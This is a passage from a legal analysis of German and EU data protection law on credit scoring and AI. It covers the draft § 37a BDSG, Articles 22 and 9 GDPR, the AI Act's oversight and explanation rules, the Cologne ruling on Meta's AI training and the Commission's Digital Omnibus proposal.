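The German government did not wait for Wiesbaden. In March 2024 it presented a bill to replace § 31 with a new § 37a, written as an exception to the ban in Article 22. Gregor Thüsing, a law professor in Bonn, went through the draft for the Bundestag. The judgment lists a G. Thüsing among SCHUFA's representatives, which is worth knowing when reading his assessment. As Thüsing, in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, explains, the draft would have barred agencies from using:

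- sensitive data, such as data on health or religion;
- a person's name or data from her use of social networks;
- payments into and out of her bank accounts;
- her address, which § 31 allowed as long as it was not the only factor.

The draft also ruled out scores for minors. Agencies would still have needed a legal basis under Article 6 to process data, because the draft did not give them a general permission to do so.

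Thüsing welcomed the bill and thought the doubts about § 31 were probably justified, but he warned against simply deleting the provision. In his view, most companies do not rely decisively on a score, so Article 22 would not apply to them, and without § 31 their customers would also lose the existing limits on scoring. A broad reading of Article 22 therefore does not remove the need for separate rules on scoring.

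Thüsing objected to a clause that tied the data to a specific purpose. On one reading, it would have stopped an agency from passing the underlying data to the bank along with the score. The bank's employees could then not have checked the score against those data when talking to the customer. The clause was meant to protect consumers, but it would have made it harder for employees to question the score, and their independent judgement can keep the score from being decisive.

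The German data protection authorities wanted a stricter law and asked the legislature to consider banning the use of a person's sex or age in scores that predict future behaviour for decisions about contracts. Thüsing disagreed about age because retirement and death can affect whether someone repays a loan.

The Bundestag did not pass the bill before its term ended early in 2025, so the bill lapsed. At that point § 31 was still in place, and the doubts about it remained.

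### Article 22 and the AI Act

Paal's articles with Hüger and Schulz examine how Article 22 fits with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Paal's publication list shows what the articles are about, but not whether he thinks the AI Act strengthens Article 22 or makes up for its gaps. The texts of the two laws suggest it does some of both.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits certain decisions in principle, whatever technology produces them. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A points table drawn up by hand would probably not be an AI system under the Act, but a decision based on it could still fall under Article 22.

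#### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust computers too much. This oversight is meant to reduce risks, according to TU Dresden's *Neue Veröffentlichung „Menschliche Aufsicht in der KI-VO“* (2024), which announces a critical article on the provision by Sven Hetmank and Philip Meinel.

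A bank could comply with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still make automated decisions. North Bank's employees can overrule every low score, but they did so in only 4 of 200 cases. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person *can* intervene, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person really takes part in the decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's score can itself be a decision even if the bank genuinely reviews it. Records from the oversight system could still help a court. If they showed that employees regularly departed from the score and gave reasons, the agency could argue that the bank did not draw strongly on it.

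#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must have based the decision on the system's output, but the decision need not be solely automated. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

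Article 86 could help an applicant at South Bank. If the bank's employees consider an AI-generated score together with her payslips, the GDPR may not entitle her to an explanation of the logic, but she can ask the bank what role the score played. The bank could answer that the score counted against her, but that it refused her mainly because she already had two loans. It might not be able to explain how the agency calculated the score. Article 86 therefore only partly solves the problem that led the CJEU to hold the agency responsible.

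Article 86 of the AI Act weakens the case for the limit in Paal's 2022 chapter. Adopted two years after the chapter appeared, it requires explanations of individual decisions for high-risk AI, including self-learning systems that are hard to explain. But it does not require a full account of a neural network's calculations, so Paal's point about technical limits still matters for how detailed an explanation can be.

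Buchner drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty in 2020. He considered automated decisions based on self-learning algorithms unlawful in principle, because nobody can document them well enough to make them comprehensible. That would protect applicants from unexplained refusals, but it would also rule out systems whose individual results a company can explain reasonably well. In a 2017 article that Buchner cites, Martini instead proposed that the law require reasons for algorithmic decisions, tests by an independent state body and continuous monitoring. Applicants would then not have to discover faulty scores themselves, a protection that neither Article 22 nor a right to an explanation can guarantee.

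## How the GDPR applies to machine learning and big data

Suppose Anna's bank wants to switch to a self-learning model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and to train it on 200,000 old applications, including hers. The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR apply to both this training and the model's later use. They require the bank to use data only for specified purposes, use no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and delete them once they have served those purposes. Paal concludes in his Cambridge chapter that AI can conflict with almost all of these principles, mainly because the EU's lawmakers gave it too little thought when they drafted the GDPR.

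### From loan files to training data

Anna gave the bank her income, rent and employer so that it could decide on her loan. Article 5(1)(b) obliges the bank to specify its purposes when it collects data. Paal thinks this conflicts with the basic idea of self-learning systems, which often find patterns that nobody was looking for. He advises companies to name AI as a purpose from the start and to document planned uses early. The word "AI" alone would probably not be enough, since he considers abstract purposes such as "advertising" too vague for consent and says the same of AI. The bank would have to write something like "to train a model that predicts whether applicants will repay".

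If the bank's form did not mention training, Article 6(4) sets the criteria for deciding whether training is compatible with the original purpose. They include the link between the two purposes, the context in which the bank collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for Anna, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The bank has a fair chance of passing this test if it trains a credit model on credit applications, but not if it sells the applications to an advertising firm to train its models.

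Paal reads the compatibility test in Article 6(4) as an additional requirement, so the bank still needs a legal basis under Article 6(1) even if the training passes. He warns that if the test is read strictly, nobody could use AI with enough legal certainty. He may since have given Article 6(4) a larger role. In *Training eines Sprachmodells in der Justiz*, a legal opinion for Bavaria's justice ministry, Paal and Radtke (2026) list it beside the legal bases in Article 6(1) as possible support for publishing court judgments.

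Data minimisation is also difficult to apply, because the bank may not know which data it needs until it has trained the model. It can leave out phone numbers, but the length of a tenancy might help to predict repayment. Paal adds that asking which data are necessary is largely meaningless if a company cannot yet say what its purpose is. The limit on storage is just as much of a problem, because old loan files are most useful for training once the bank knows who repaid, which is also when it may have to delete them. Paal also fears that restricting access to some data sources will distort a model's results.

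### A legal basis for training

The GDPR prohibits processing personal data unless one of the legal bases in Article 6(1) applies. The bank needed Anna's data to consider her application, but it can do that without training a new model on them, so the contract basis doesn't cover the training. Paal thinks that for AI, only consent and the balancing of interests matter much in practice.

Paal has little faith in consent and calls the requirements for valid consent "more fictional than practicable". A company cannot properly tell people what they are agreeing to if it does not know what its model will learn, and people are hardly free to refuse if the company dominates its market or they have no real alternative.

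If Anna withdrew her consent, the bank would have to erase her data. It could easily delete her file, but training on the file has slightly changed a very large number of the model's internal weights, and the bank cannot isolate those changes. It might have to retrain the model without her data, and do so again whenever another customer withdrew consent. Paal doubts that a duty to delete is practicable in such cases, and he notes that switching to another legal basis after consent has failed could look contradictory.

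The remaining legal basis is the balancing of interests under Article 6(1)(f). The bank needs a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and Anna's interests must not outweigh it. Paal criticises the provision as vague and looks to courts, industry codes of conduct and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, to make it more precise. In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI training, subject to this three-part test in each case.

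Article 9 sets a stricter rule for sensitive data. Paal expected better analysis to bring more and more data within it, and asked whether it covers information that reveals nothing sensitive to an ordinary observer. He suggested that, if it does, lawmakers might add an exception for AI to Article 9(2). The CJEU has since read the article broadly. In a 2024 case about medicines ordered online, it held that data are health data if someone can infer a person's state of health from them by combination or deduction.

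### Predictions and systems that keep learning

The GDPR requires accurate data, and Paal distinguishes between a system's input and its output. A record that Anna missed a payment in March is either true or false, whereas a 91 per cent chance that she will repay is a forecast, which is not false just because she later defaults. The forecast can still be bad if the bank used someone else's debts to calculate it, and if the system is a black box, she and the bank may both fail to notice the error.

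The distinction works well for scores but less well for chatbots, which became popular after he wrote the chapter. If a chatbot writes that Anna went bankrupt in 2019, that is a statement of fact, even though the chatbot chose the words based on probabilities. Paal and Radtke consider this risk and suggest that a language model used in the courts have a low "temperature", a setting that makes it choose more probable words.

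Before high-risk processing, a company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35. The company has to describe the processing, assess the risks and plan measures against them. Paal thinks the use of new AI systems may trigger this duty automatically, but he highly doubts that anyone can fulfil it for programs that keep developing unpredictably.

This objection is strongest for a model that learns from every new customer. Many companies instead train a model, fix its weights and release a new version months later, so they can assess each version separately. Paal and Radtke similarly recommend that user input should not directly improve models used by the courts.

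### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The bank could avoid most of these rules by making the loan files anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Removing names is not enough, since a dentist with five children in a village of 800 people is easy to identify without one. Paal thinks the claim that almost all anonymised data can be re-identified is far too broad, but he considers location data practically impossible to anonymise. He also warns that anonymity can weaken as data sets grow and methods improve, and doubts that comprehensive anonymisation is currently possible.

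Paal discusses two alternatives, synthetic and pseudonymised data. Synthetic data imitate the statistical patterns of real files, and he would treat them like anonymous data if nobody can trace them back to a person. Pseudonymised data carry a code instead of a name. He writes that pseudonymisation could take some processing outside the GDPR, but this could be true only for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The data remain personal for a bank that keeps the key to the codes.

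The opinion by Paal and Radtke applies these ideas to a language model that Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia want for helping judges, for instance by listing which facts are in dispute in a tenancy case. The developers would train it on judgments and case files after using a program from Erlangen to remove identifying details. The program finds 94 to 96 per cent of direct identifiers, such as names and addresses, in judgments. At 95 per cent, 50 out of 1,000 names would remain, so Paal and Radtke think the program alone probably does not make the texts anonymous.

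They nevertheless conclude that the trained model would in principle contain no personal data. Training converts text into probabilities for short strings of characters. A name usually consists of several such strings, so the model is unlikely to represent a particular name clearly. Text that appears many times is riskier, and the developers would have to check it especially carefully. The conclusion also depends on safeguards against identifying people by other details. For example, the ministries could restrict access to court staff and use a filter that compares names in the output with those in the case file.

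If the ministries published the model's weights, anyone could run it without the filter. Paal and Radtke think the model would then probably count as personal data, though publication might still be lawful if the developers had trained it only on judgments anonymised well enough to publish. Because they think identifiability depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, whether the GDPR applies to the same weights can vary with the setting, but this makes the law's application depend on software settings that an operator can quickly change.

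Others are more willing to treat language models as personal data. In a contribution to a consultation on language models, Pesch (2025) refers to earlier work with Rainer Böhme on how models can retain personal data from their training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the opposite view in a 2024 discussion paper, but Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that the commissioner abandoned that view at a hearing in Cologne in May 2025.

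### Data as a source of market power

A company with many users can collect more data, use it to build better products and so attract more users. Since 2017, German competition law has expressly listed access to relevant data among the factors for assessing a company's market power. That same year, Paal and Hennemann published *Big Data im Recht*, an article analysing big data under both competition and data law. In 2018 they wrote *Big Data as an Asset*, an opinion on data in competition law for the research project ABIDA.

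Paal's reason for this approach, given in the Cambridge chapter, is that the GDPR has no specific rules to contain private power, while competition law expressly covers the abuse of a dominant position and has an established system for sanctioning it. He also fears that large companies could act as "substitute legislators" by turning their technical standards and business models into something like law.

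Paal's example is the German Federal Cartel Office's case against Facebook, which was merging data about its users from different sources. The office treated terms that broke data protection law as a possible abuse of market power. In 2023 the CJEU confirmed that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR in such a case. Competition law thus addresses the weakness he sees in consent, which is that people cannot freely agree to the terms of a service they can hardly avoid. It would not help Anna much, because her bank probably has many competitors.

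The EU has since addressed the conflict over Facebook in legislation. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from combining personal data from their different core services without the user's consent.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia relied on this rule and on the GDPR when it tried to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected its application for an injunction on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). Meta began the training four days later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

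Paal published a long article on AI training with public data in the journal *ZfDR* in 2024 and an English chapter on the subject in 2025. The court cites the article repeatedly. One citation supports a point against Meta, that the risks weigh more heavily when countless people can use a model and the training data contain a lot of information about individuals. Another concerns possible ways to reconcile AI's need for large amounts of data with data minimisation, none of which the court found reliable enough in urgent proceedings.

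The court first held that Meta would not be "combining" data under the Digital Markets Act, because it would put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set without linking the same person's data across the two networks. The judges acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that the rule aims to stop platforms from exploiting the advantages of pooled data. Their reading protects people from cross-platform profiles but does little about the market power that comes from having more training data than anyone else.

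In balancing the interests under the GDPR, the court accepted Meta's wish to offer an AI assistant adapted to regional habits as a legitimate interest. It also accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data, and rejected the demand that Meta justify every data point. The court thought users had to expect AI training only for what they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. For older posts, it relied mainly on users' ability to object or make their posts private. It added that a missing impact assessment could lead to a fine but would not make the training unlawful.

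The decision is weaker on people who appear in someone else's posts. Suppose a friend of Anna's who has never used Facebook appears in a public post about a hospital visit. The friend cannot change the post's settings, and only the account holder can make an effective objection. The court recognized this gap but considered the intrusion fairly small, partly because Meta removes some identifying details and a single mention is likely to get lost in the mass of data.

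The hospital visit is also sensitive information. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the friend published nothing. In 2023 the CJEU held that the ban in Article 9 covers a whole data set collected together if even one item in it is sensitive and no exception applies, whatever the company's intentions. The Cologne judges avoided this result by applying the reasoning of a search engine case, in which the ban took effect only after the person concerned made a request. They argued that the EU could hardly want to lead the world in AI and also make training with mass data impossible.

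That argument is weak because a search engine can remove a link after a request, whereas a developer can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent, as the court itself noted. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The EDPB's opinion on AI models doesn't settle the point either, because it expressly leaves out sensitive data, according to slides from DSRI (2025), a German foundation for law and informatics. The ruling rests on a preliminary assessment, and the judges said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider asking the CJEU.

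Paal reviewed the ruling in the journal *RDV* in 2025, focusing on sensitive data. His publication list gives the review's subject but not his conclusion.

### Paal's case for reform

Paal thinks interpreting the GDPR better will not be enough to solve these problems. He mainly criticizes the regulation for applying in much the same way whenever data relate to a person, although a shop's delivery list and a credit agency's database carry very different risks. He would at least partly replace the general prohibition with a broader clause whose requirements increase with the risk. He also proposes considering a separate legal basis for AI, with predictable rules for each sector and adequate protection of fundamental rights.

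Paal wants protection to depend less on the relationship between one company and one person. A model trained on 200,000 applications also affects future applicants whose data was not used to train it, and Anna's consent doesn't protect them. Technical standards and effective supervision could protect them better. He still wants to keep individual protection, which he sees as what distinguishes Europe's approach from those of the United States and China.

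Paal's own analysis points to a difficulty with the proposed risk-based law. If nobody can foresee what a self-learning system will find, it is hard to say in advance that a use is low-risk. The present rules are blunt, but they apply before anyone knows how harmful the processing will be. A risk-based law would need a duty to reassess a system when it is put to new uses, and authorities able to check companies' assessments.

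In 2026, Paal wrote about reform again in a *ZfDR* article on balancing data protection and data use. By then, the European Commission had made its own reform proposal.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, in November 2025. Three of its changes to the GDPR matter most here:

- Article 22 would state when automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.
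- A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, unless another law requires consent. They would still have to balance those interests against people's rights, and people could object unconditionally.
- A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remain in AI systems or training sets despite efforts to keep them out. A company would have to remove any it finds, or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the system from revealing them.

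The first change would help Anna's bank, though she could still demand that a person review the refusal.

The rule on legitimate interests changes less than the separate legal basis Paal has in mind, because it keeps the case-by-case balancing that he blames for much of the uncertainty. The exception for sensitive data is closer to his suggestion of adding AI to Article 9(2). It would also give Meta's training a stronger legal justification than the Cologne court's comparison with search engines does.

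The package was still a proposal in spring 2026. The current GDPR continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a new text.

Critics object that the exception for sensitive data gives companies a reason to collect more data, since removing sensitive data from a huge training set is more likely to take disproportionate effort. They also see a conflict with the CJEU's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025, which requires an online marketplace to check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. The first objection is persuasive as long as the company chooses the size of the data set. Lawmakers could partly address it by requiring companies to show that a smaller or cleaner set would not have worked.

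The critics also point out that some of the promised protections, such as respect for technical opt-out signals, appear only in the proposal's non-binding recitals. The proposal has no procedure for people without an account and no rules for open-source models. Anna's friend would have an unconditional right to object, but she might never learn that her hospital visit was in the training data. The proposal also doesn't specify how she could reach the company or how quickly it would have to respond.
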